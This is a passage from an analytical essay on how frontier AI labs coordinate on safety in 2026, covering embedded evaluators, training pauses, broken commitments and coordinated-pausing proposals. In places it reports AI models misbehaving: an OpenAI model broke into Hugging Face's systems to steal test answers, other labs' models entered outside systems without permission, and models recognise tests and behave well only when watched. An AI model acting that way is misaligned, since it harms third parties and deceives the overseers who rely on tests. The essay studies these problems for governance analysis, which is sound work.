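In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed making such access permanent. Each frontier lab would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. These embedded evaluators would check whether the lab kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. Amodei called this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down, and committed Anthropic to it regardless of what other labs did. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same, according to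 ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

Anthropic announced on October 15, 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had begun giving a METR team this kind of access. The team's six members have company equipment, desks and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They do not see customer data, legally privileged material or, in most cases, the models' architecture. Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators also work with other companies and could leak it by accident.

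As 春夏冬's article sets out, Anthropic sorts its outside evaluators into three tiers, with METR so far the only one in the third.

| Tier | What evaluators see | What they may publish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What Anthropic selects for a narrow question | Only what Anthropic approves |
| 2 | More than in tier 1 | Their findings, without approval, although Anthropic can remove information in agreed categories |
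| 3 | Roughly what an employee sees, including training and safeguards in operation | The same as in tier 2 |

METR may publish its view of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safeguards, and Anthropic cannot veto it. But Anthropic makes the final decision on whether a passage falls into a category it may remove, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) also reports. If Anthropic removes something, METR can tell the public how much access it had and whether it thought the removals were justified, so readers would know that something was missing but not what it was.

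The team reports publicly, not privately to other labs. Anthropic requires METR to keep the team's work separate from that of its other staff, including those who work with Anthropic on other projects. Rival labs therefore learn only what METR publishes, at the same time as everyone else. The timing is useful because labs can respond together more easily to a public signal than to private ones.

Anthropic and Amodei compare the evaluators with bank examiners. Banks know more about their own risks than outsiders do, so regulators station examiners inside the largest ones to spot trouble before it threatens the public. Those examiners work for an authority that can demand documents and order changes, and they generally keep their findings secret from the public and from other banks. METR can publish but has no power to give orders, so it is weaker than a bank examiner at correcting a lab but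 better at informing the lab's rivals. Even legal authority does not always get problems fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings, according to the Federal Reserve's own review.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers no. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties could not audit a company, that METR has too few people for the job, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has granted METR.

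METR's published work partly answers this criticism. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its autumn assessment, and it had already publicly rejected one of the company's main safety arguments. The objection about withdrawal is harder to answer, since a lab that planned to break a promise could first end the evaluators' access. Every rival could at least see that warning. A lab could also keep the evaluators but show them less, which would be harder to notice.

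Payment could also compromise evaluators' independence. Accenture, a consulting company, is to evaluate Anthropic's models as well, and Anthropic is paying it directly. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund such work and no standard for what evaluators should see or how they should report. Without common standards, two labs could both claim to have embedded evaluators while revealing very different things. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has warned that inconsistent methods make evaluations hard to compare. Rivals can see more of Anthropic through its arrangement, but they would have to make similar arrangements for Anthropic to learn more about them.

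### How open the labs are

Two indices compare how much labs disclose. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford, covers 100 kinds of information about a company's main model and how the company built and distributes it, with one point for each kind disclosed. For the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, a panel of experts grades companies in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing, using public information and a questionnaire. The table gives results from the December 2025 editions.

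| Lab | Transparency score out of 100 | Safety grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | C+ |
| Google | 41 | C |
| OpenAI | 35 | C+ |
| DeepSeek | 32 | D |
| Meta | 31 | D |
| xAI | 14 | D |

The average transparency score among 13 companies was about 40, down from 58 in 2024. Part of the fall may reflect tougher questions, since the researchers had revised their list. IBM, which is not a frontier lab, came first with 95. The members of the Frontier Model Forum scored in the middle, and the researchers suggest that such companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a low score but have little to gain from a high one. If so, concern for reputation gives labs little reason to disclose anything their rivals do not.

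The transparency index measures whether a company has disclosed something, but the disclosure may not help anyone monitor the company. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* shows that Anthropic earned its point for explaining how it acquires training data by citing a system card that listed the kinds of sources it used. That list may interest publishers and users, but it would not help a rival judge whether Anthropic was keeping to a safety schedule.

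The safety index comes closer to measuring conduct, but its grades depend on the judgment of a small panel that mostly sees what companies choose to reveal, so a lab with good private practices could score badly. The institute also campaigns for limits on AI and organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, so critics may doubt its neutrality. Both sets of results predate SB 53 and embedded evaluators, and neither index covers a lab's internal models.

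### What rivals still cannot see

Labs know least about what their rivals do with models before release. System cards come out after that period, California's summaries of internal risks go to officials, and METR's pilot covered four companies at one point in time. A lab could therefore break an agreement to slow down long before its rivals could respond.

Rivals also know little about how fast research is moving inside a lab. METR has made the most thorough attempt to find out. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how a METR team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, spent just over eleven weeks inside Anthropic, finishing on October 29. The team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test results, computing power, staff numbers and use of AI.

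METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Progress had sped up by a factor of 1.9 on Anthropic's capability index, but by only 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. The gap may exist because the earlier scores of Anthropic's models were too low, or because other labs tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. METR could not settle the matter even with its level of access, so rivals who see only public scores have little chance of doing so.

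The public could not fully check the estimate either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The terms of the assessment allowed it to remove anything non-public, and its stated reason was that the material "could accelerate other AI developers". This is a fair concern, because evidence of how fast a lab is moving may also reveal its methods. But the removal leaves rivals relying on METR's judgment about the kind of conduct an agreement on pace would need to cover.

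Faster research also makes every delay in reporting matter more. If a lab progresses twice as fast as before, a four-month-old report misses as much progress as an eight-month-old report used to.

Rivals also cannot easily confirm that a lab has slowed down. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training in 2026 to improve safety, but other labs could not inspect the training runs to check. Embedded evaluators could in principle confirm a slowdown, because they see training while it happens.

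Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may behave better than they would in ordinary use, which also weakens almost every channel that relies on testing. METR raised this concern in its review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, according to a summary by the news aggregator PulseAugur. Cotra adds that it is hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or only taught it to do well on the tests.

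Suppose outsiders think there is a 20% chance that a model would misbehave in real use. A well-behaved model always passes a certain test, while a badly behaved one fails it 60% of the time if it doesn't realise it is being tested. A pass then lowers their estimate from 20% to 9%. If the badly behaved model recognises the test 80% of the time and then behaves well, a pass lowers the estimate only to 18%.

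The problem would affect system cards, cross-evaluations and outside benchmarks alike, so agreement among them would be less reassuring than it looks. Records of how a model behaved during real work inside the lab would be harder to distort in this way. Labs rarely publish those records, but embedded evaluators can see them.

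## How labs have treated their own promises and one another's

The labs' past conduct allows a rough test of the theory. If labs practise direct reciprocity, they should change course when a rival does, and if reputation works, a lab should lose something by breaking a promise. Labs have made many public promises since 2023, and researchers have checked whether they kept some of them.

### How well companies kept their early promises

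In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Among other things, they promised to let outsiders test their models, share information about risks and protect model weights from theft. Nine more companies joined over the next year. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored all 16 using a rubric for each commitment. They counted only what the companies had disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was just over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

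The scores mainly show how much of each promise outsiders could check. A company that scored zero may still have guarded its weights, because companies have good reasons not to describe their security in public. A high score also doesn't prove that the promise changed anything, since the company may have promised what it already did. Rivals face the same limit when deciding whether to rely on a promise, because they cannot count on restraint they are unable to observe.

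At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to assess the risks of their frontier models before and during training, and to halt development of a model if they could not make it safe (ITPro, *Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, and Google just promised to halt AI development*). Four more companies joined later. They were all to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR counted 12 companies with such a framework, so eight of the 20 had not delivered one that METR recognised. The pledge had no penalty for missing the deadline.

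*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached only 52%. Nearly all the frameworks failed to specify the capabilities at which the company would stop development, although this was an important part of the Seoul pledge. Without that information, outsiders can hardly show that a lab failed to stop when it should have. The standard is demanding, however, and the study grades what companies wrote, not what they did.

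### Promises that depend on rivals

Some labs say in their frameworks that their restraint depends on their competitors. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also said it would keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Anthropic had included a similar clause in its policy in October 2024. Google DeepMind wrote in 2025 that its adoption of some protocols might depend on whether others adopted them.

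The companies argue that one lab's caution protects nobody if a dangerous capability is already available elsewhere. Critics reply that the least careful developer then sets the standard for everyone. Which side is right depends on the kind of danger. If one unprotected model gives terrorists a 10% chance of causing a disaster, a second adds little, because the terrorists need only one. But if each lab without safeguards has an independent 10% chance of losing control of its own model, a second such lab raises the total risk from 10% to 19%, adding almost as much risk as the first.

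These clauses look like tit for tat and could deter a little. A lab gains less by cutting its safeguards if it expects rivals to cut theirs soon afterwards. But under OpenAI's rule, a rival that cut its safeguards would keep part of its advantage, because OpenAI promises to stay more careful than that rival. The trigger is also a release, which comes after months of internal use, when much of the racing takes place. And OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival's safeguards are comparable, so two labs with such clauses could each conclude that the other had moved first. The requirement to announce any adjustment is the most useful part, because it would give all the labs the same signal at the same time.

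Anthropic made a bigger change in February 2026. In its 2023 policy, it had promised to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind their capabilities, whatever other labs did. The third version of the policy dropped that commitment and separated the measures Anthropic would take alone from those it recommended for the whole industry. Anthropic now promised to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

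Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping would not help anyone if competitors continued. Anthropic also argued that a single company could not implement some of the strongest security measures alone, and that governments had not acted as it had hoped in 2023. In the same article, Chris Painter of METR said the change showed that methods for assessing and reducing risk were falling behind the models. He also worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could build up slowly without any single moment setting off an alarm.

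Game theory gives some support to each side. An unconditional promise to stop gives rivals no reason to stop as well, so a conditional one could be an improvement. The most helpful promise would be "we will stop if you do", but Anthropic's new condition for a delay concerns its own position in the race. That condition gives a rival no assurance that Anthropic would slow down if the rival did, and the rival might even worry that Anthropic would use the chance to catch up.

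Anthropic announced the change and had not publicly reached the point where the old promise would have forced it to stop. It therefore withdrew the promise before it had to act on it, rather than secretly breaking it. But rivals and the public had relied on the commitment to hold in the circumstances Kaplan described, when competitors pressed ahead and stopping was expensive.

### From the July statement to the September endorsements

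Between July and November 2026, the labs and their staff took six notable steps towards restraint.

| Date | Step | Conditional on rivals? | Could rivals check it? | Did rivals match it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late July | Over 1,000 lab employees ask for tools to slow AI development | Yes, it seeks joint action | Yes, names are public | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it |
| August 18 | OpenAI announces a two-week pause of some training | No | Barely | No known match |
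| September 12 | Heads of four labs endorse a slower pace | Largely | Only the words | Yes, within nine hours |
| September 20 to October 1 | OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models | No | Barely | No known match |
| September 29 | Six companies sign a White House accord | No stated condition | Little | Yes, they signed together |
| November 30 | Anthropic announces a training delay | No | Partly, through embedded evaluators | Too early to tell |

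The statement followed a serious accident. An OpenAI model taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers (Fortune, 2026). Hugging Face contained the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to its own testing. Experts told Fortune that no company could credibly slow down alone.

In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), employees of the leading labs asked the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. An early version had 1,171 signatures, and a later copy had 1,386. The signers included Amodei, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and senior researchers at Google and Meta. Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that staff of Musk's xAI were conspicuously absent. He also stresses that the letter asks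 for the ability to coordinate later, without calling for a change of pace now.

Mowshowitz also reproduces a count by Andrew Trask, who divided the signatures by the number of employees each lab had on LinkedIn. About 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The overall share was low partly because the organisers focused on senior people. The differences between labs could come from different beliefs or from how widely the letter circulated in each company.

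A lab's employees risked little by signing, especially once their own chief scientist had signed, so the statement is poor evidence of what any lab would give up but better evidence of beliefs. In a coordination game, a lab needs to know that its rivals also fear the outcome, and hundreds of named employees at rival companies had now said so in public. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave this as a reason for signing and hoped labs would start designing coordination mechanisms before the government became involved. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could destroy humanity, thought the wording too soft. Terms such as "emerging risks" let readers think of present-day security failures, while some signers meant human extinction. That vagueness makes coordination harder, because people who agree on the words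 may disagree about when to use the tools.

According to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026), OpenAI announced on August 18 a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and reward. No other leading lab is known to have joined in. The accident at Hugging Face had already given OpenAI its own reasons to stop and check its models.

Labs seem to have followed one another in admitting failures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases of its models entering other organisations' systems without permission, and that Meta and OpenAI disclosed incidents of their own. All three had reported at least one by early August. One lab's disclosure may have made the next lab's less embarrassing. It is just as likely that the Hugging Face break-in led the others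 to search their own records and find similar problems. Either way, all of the labs may have learned more because one lab's failure was visible.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the heads of four labs endorsed a slower pace on September 12. Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* at 10 a.m. An hour later Musk, who had stayed out of earlier appeals, wrote, "Dario is right." Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. Hassabis agreed at 7 p.m. but said the details needed working through.

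Rivals responded faster to this step than to any other in 2026, but only with statements. Only Amodei's offer of embedded evaluators and Altman's promise to follow committed anyone to a particular action. Altman also said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, according to ABC News. The proposals about the speed of development depended on other labs and on governments, and Amodei wrote that democracies could slow down only as much as their lead over China allowed.

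The four men had other reasons to agree that day. Berkowitz notes that the US midterm elections were 51 days away, members of Congress wanted to act, and Senator Bernie Sanders was pressing for a ban on the most advanced AI. Endorsing a moderate plan could help the labs avoid a harsher one. An Anthropic researcher's public resignation had also just put pressure on all of them at once. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He said that failing to do so would show their appeal was an attempt to capture regulators or influence the election.

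Altman disclosed the same weekend that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do. The delay was less of a sacrifice than it looks, because by the end of the month OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors instead, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

### What the White House accord committed companies to

On September 29, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signers were Amodei, Musk, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes chips for the labs. Mascellino describes a two-page document, one page of which holds the signatures. It sets out four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

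- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use, and stop it from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord creates no legal duty, but Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks treated it as proof that the companies had accepted responsibility.

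The accord resembles the chemical industry's Responsible Care program more than the nuclear industry's inspections. It requires outside auditors from the start, which the chemical companies added only later. But the auditors report to each company's own board, so rivals would learn about a breach only if the company published it. None of the four layers limits how fast a company may advance. Each company is left to monitor itself, since the signers declare that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*).

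Deutscher also observes that the companies already followed several of the practices. Their signatures are therefore little evidence of whether they would accept a restraint they disliked. Musk's signature is somewhat stronger evidence, because xAI had scored worse on disclosure than its rivals and had more to change. The regular meetings could matter most in the long run, because rivals can use them to raise complaints, although the accord does not oblige anyone to answer.

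### The pauses in training

Brockman signed during OpenAI's second pause. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, the company says it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models on September 20, after a research model gained limited internet access, and resumed on October 1. It now trains frontier models without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

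The pause was a sacrifice for OpenAI and was more specific than anything in the accord. It was also a reaction to the company's own accident. OpenAI stopped training because a safeguard had failed and resumed after tightening its safeguards, regardless of what Anthropic or Google did in the meantime. It did not slow down in other ways. On September 29, during the pause, OpenAI presented a large set of new products at its developer conference, and rivals could see those launches but not the halted training.

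OpenAI gave its own failure as the reason for the pause. The pause could be read as an answer to Sacks, since it began only a week after his dare, but the stated reason would then be odd. A lab that wanted credit for cooperation would have done better to announce the pause in advance and invite its rivals to join.

Anthropic came closer to that in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from text and other data. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment, or how reliably it acts as its developers intend. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. He also said that the delay could grow longer, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals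 training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical staff from advancing its models to safety projects. Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each frontier model before using it for research into better ones.

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It may be substantial for Anthropic's position, but it slows the field much less. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay, and so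 does the other labs' work.

The less publicised 14-day wait may have a larger effect. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) put that wait into the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress.

| Wait before using each new frontier model for AI research | Delay in reaching superintelligence |
|---|---|
| 14 days | 37 days |
| 60 days | 126 days |

The total delay exceeds a single wait because the rule applies to one new model after another. Each wait slows researchers only a little, since they can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had proposed that labs wait 60 to 90 days, and had written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would provide about four months of extra time. All these figures depend on one group's model of how quickly AI will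 automate research, and the two estimates have different end points, so their ratio means little. By both estimates, Anthropic's steps are small compared with what Amodei says is needed.

Lifland objected more broadly that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown, which would need an agreement with China. Anyone following his plan would pause at once and use the time to negotiate. Amodei wrote that stopping was "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. The two disagree about the size of the danger as much as about strategy, and a lab that shared Lifland's view of the danger would consider a six-week delay inadequate.

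Readers of StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asked whether the delay was real. One suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the time and computing power on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that if the announcement were a cover for racing ahead, an insider would probably reveal it. METR's team, which has been inside Anthropic since October, could confirm whether the pretraining run had started, but could not easily tell whether Anthropic would have started it sooner without the new policy.

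A third reader expected Anthropic to keep its word until superintelligence was a few months away, because defecting now would give up its trustworthiness for a small gain. A selfish player in the model of Kreps and colleagues would behave the same way, so keeping its word for now is weak evidence of Anthropic's motives.

Anthropic also had reasons to delay that had nothing to do with cooperation, such as better protecting its weights, its most valuable property. Another commenter on the same post, RogerDearnaley, suggested that Chinese labs were falling behind because American companies had made their models harder to copy, which would make a delay less dangerous for Anthropic. RogerDearnaley also noted that OpenAI had lost about as much time to its own safety problems that autumn. If so, Anthropic may have been matching a rival's slowdown or merely using the extra time it created, and the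 delay would have looked the same in either case.

### Whether good practice spreads

Amodei argues that labs respond to each other in a gentler way than retaliation. In what he calls the "Race to the Top", a company shows that a responsible practice is possible and gains from it, which gives its rivals a reason to copy it. His main example is recruits who tell rival companies why they chose Anthropic, and he adds that customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. He concedes that the method works best for the leading company, but that taking the lead also speeds up the whole field.

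Some of the record fits this account. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety frameworks within eight months of Anthropic's first one in September 2023. Within days of Amodei's essay, Altman promised to copy the embedded evaluators. Researchers also seem to like working for Anthropic. In May 2025 the investment firm SignalFire reported that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the reverse. The high share of Anthropic's staff who signed the July statement also suggests that the company attracts people who worry about AI. That would give a rival hoping to hire them a reason to copy its practices.

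Each of these facts has other possible explanations. The British government asked leading labs to publish safety policies before its summit in November 2023, and the Seoul pledge later required them, so the frameworks might have spread without any pressure from recruits. SignalFire's figures reflect pay, growth and the appeal of the work as well as safety. Above all, Amodei is the source of the recruitment story and the person with most to gain from it, and he offers no figures that others could check.

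Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, raises two further objections. The first is that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may cite a practice because they know Anthropic values it, which would mislead other companies about its importance. This could still spread a good practice for a while, but rivals would drop it if it did not bring them better recruits. The second, more basic objection is that a company that races to build powerful AI in order to lead on safety draws its rivals into competing on both. If its safety practices are inadequate even at their best, that is a bad trade, particularly since Amodei admits that getting rivals to compete on safety also works to some extent from second place.

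Labs can also copy one another's weaker commitments. Once Anthropic and OpenAI had both written that a competitor's carelessness might justify weaker safeguards, later companies had a respectable precedent for the same clause. The practices that have spread so far, such as publishing frameworks and admitting evaluators, do not require a lab to slow down. There is no example yet of a lab that slowed down and led others to follow in the way Amodei describes.

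### What broken promises have cost

OpenAI provides the clearest case of an apparently broken promise. In July 2023 it said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured to a new team working on the control of superintelligent AI. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that the team had never received anything close to that share. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had just resigned. Leike complained publicly that safety had taken second place to products, and joined Anthropic, a rival lab. Investors seemed less troubled and raised their valuation of OpenAI from $86 billion in early 2024 to $157 billion that October.

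Google faced a similar accusation in 2025, when it released an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published the first safety documentation about three weeks later. Sixty British members of parliament signed a letter in August calling this a breach of the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was meeting the commitments. Google reported that monthly users of the Gemini app grew from 400 million in May to 650 million in October. Few of those users are likely to have heard of the Seoul commitments, and late publication did not make the product any worse for them.

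Anthropic's February change later drew more organised criticism. On November 18, 2026, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision to drop its commitment to pause. They counted more than 1,000 signers within a week, ranging from safety researchers to people who want AI development to go faster.

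The statement shows that outsiders can remember a broken or withdrawn promise and act on it nine months later. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Anthropic's shares began trading the next day, after a public offering that raised $81 billion, the largest on record. Most investors had presumably decided before they saw the statement, so the offering is a better test of how they responded to the February decision, which had been public for months. Investors had also seen Anthropic's prospectus, which, Basu notes, warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". They still bought shares, as expected, since they own a share of the profits and bear only a small part of the danger.

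The statement could also discourage labs from making firm promises. Anthropic drew criticism for withdrawing a promise that most of its rivals had never made in so strong a form. If critics punish withdrawal more severely than silence, cautious lawyers will advise companies to avoid promises they could later be accused of breaking. To prevent this, a record of conduct would also have to count the absence of a commitment against a lab.

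Customers have sometimes reacted quickly. In the same week that Anthropic changed its policy, it refused to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and OpenAI then announced an agreement with the Pentagon. Sensor Tower, a market research firm, estimated that on February 28 American users deleted the ChatGPT app at nearly four times the previous day's rate, and Claude became the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States. This is the strongest sign that conduct can affect a lab's business. But the issue was easy to understand and dominated the news, and switching apps was quick. The episode also obscures any reaction to Anthropic's dropped safety pledge, since the same customers were rewarding the company for its refusal.

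A later case is weak evidence for the same conclusion. On September 29, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking other organisations. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the company's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly unchanged in two months. OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. Even if the report is right, customers may have left for better models or lower prices, and new releases from Anthropic and Google that autumn gave them alternatives.

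### Why so few cases cannot establish cause

Rapid growth hides most penalties. OpenAI's valuation rose by 83% in the year it apparently broke its promise on computing power. If the breach lowered that valuation by a tenth, from what would have been about $174 billion to $157 billion, nobody could tell from the actual figure alone. To measure the penalty, researchers would need to compare OpenAI with a similar company that kept its promise, and there are too few frontier labs to provide one.

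The order of events is also weak evidence of reciprocity. If Anthropic was certain to announce a delay between July 1 and November 30, and picked the day at random without regard to OpenAI, there is a 68% chance that the day would fall after OpenAI's August announcement. Someone who initially thought Anthropic was equally likely to be following OpenAI or acting independently should therefore raise the probability of following to only about 60%, even if a follower would always have announced second.

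The labs also all read about the break-in at Hugging Face, faced the same election and worried about similar behaviour in their own models. Any of these could lead several labs to become more careful within a few months, without one responding to another. Observers could also miss a real response, because a lab that privately held back a training run because a rival had done so might never announce it, for fear of alarming investors or attracting antitrust scrutiny.

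Secret defections leave even less trace. Labs publicise their pauses and choose when to do so, but a lab that quietly sped up during a rival's pause would not disclose it. The public record therefore contains far more restraint than betrayal, whatever the true proportions. It can show that costly pauses happen and that some were unilateral, but not what the other labs were doing in their data centres during the eleven days when OpenAI's were partly idle.

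## Proposals for shared disclosure and a common record of conduct

When OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September 2026, its rivals had no obligation to stop too and could barely check that it had stopped. Several proposals would create such an obligation, make checking easier, or both. One would require every lab to pause when any lab's model fails a safety test. Others would share incident reports among labs, keep a public register of promises and breaches, or give such tasks to a standards body that three labs have been planning.

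### Pausing together after a failed test

Two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI worked out a detailed scheme in 2023. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, set out five steps:

1. Labs or outside evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to design biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, holds back its release and does the same with similar models. The developer also restricts access to similar models already on sale and stops publishing related research.
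3. The other labs learn of the failure and pause their own similar models.
4. The developer locks the model down, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes once the model passes a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

A lab that pauses alone falls behind its rivals, which gives it a reason to test leniently or explain away a bad result. If its rivals have to pause too, it has much less to lose from an honest test. Alaga and Schuett add that each lab would have a reason to share safety research, since a failure at any lab could make them all pause. They cite a survey of 51 experts, 93% of whom agreed that labs should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. But the survey statement did not mention pausing because of a rival's model, which is the more demanding part of the scheme.

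The scheme comes in four versions.

| Version | Who tests | How other labs find out | Who enforces the pause | Who decides when to resume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Labs or outsiders | Published results | Nobody, apart from public pressure | Each lab |
| Agreement between labs | An auditor | The developer tells them | The other labs, through contractual penalties | The labs together |
| One auditor for all labs | The auditor | The auditor tells them | The auditor, under its contracts | The auditor |
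| Legal requirement | An auditor | The regulator tells them | The regulator, through fines | The regulator |

Alaga and Schuett think the law should eventually require pauses, but they consider a single auditor the most promising way to coordinate them in the meantime. The auditor would apply the same tests and thresholds to every lab and could partly check compliance through its access to the models. A lab could still break its contract and pay damages, because courts rarely force a company to keep such a promise. Alaga and Schuett suggest tying the penalties to revenue, or having cloud companies cut off computing power to a lab that ignores a pause. A cutoff would have little effect on Google, which owns its data centres.

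False alarms would do less harm here than under the grim trigger. Suppose four labs each test two new models a year, and a test wrongly fails a safe model 3% of the time. The chance of at least one mistaken pause in a year is then 22%. If each pause lasts two months, the labs lose about two weeks a year on average, but they stop and restart together, and no race follows.

Labs could abuse the scheme more easily than they could trigger it by accident. A leading lab could fail its own model on purpose to hold back its rivals, and a trailing lab could do the same to gain time to catch up. Alaga and Schuett propose making the tests transparent and protecting whistleblowers, since faking a failure would probably involve several teams. Having an outside auditor run the tests would make faking a failure even harder.

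The scheme doesn't define how dangerous a capability must be to trigger a pause or which models count as "similar". A rival could avoid almost any pause by arguing that its model was different. The scheme also limits danger rather than speed, so a lab could keep racing for as long as its models passed. Labs that kept improving their methods during a pause could make a sudden leap when it ended.

Labs might also train their models to pass the tests. Alaga and Schuett propose secret test questions and checks that the released model is the one the auditor tested. OpenAI's documentation showed that outsiders had tested a different version of GPT-4 from the one the company released. Neither measure deals with a model that detects a test and behaves well only during it.

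Finally, a notice that a model has failed shows rivals how far the lab's capabilities have advanced, which can make a race more dangerous. Members of the scheme would at least have to stop when they received the notice, but a lab outside it would learn that the capability was within reach without having to stop.

### Passing on incidents without names

Incident sharing requires much less of labs. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists it as one way for labs to work together, alongside joint testing, shared computing power for safety work and agreed pauses. A lab would report a failure or near miss to an intermediary, which would remove the lab's name and any detail that could help an attacker, then warn the other labs. The Frontier Model Forum already passes some warnings between its members, although Felstead notes that the Forum has published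 very little about how this works.

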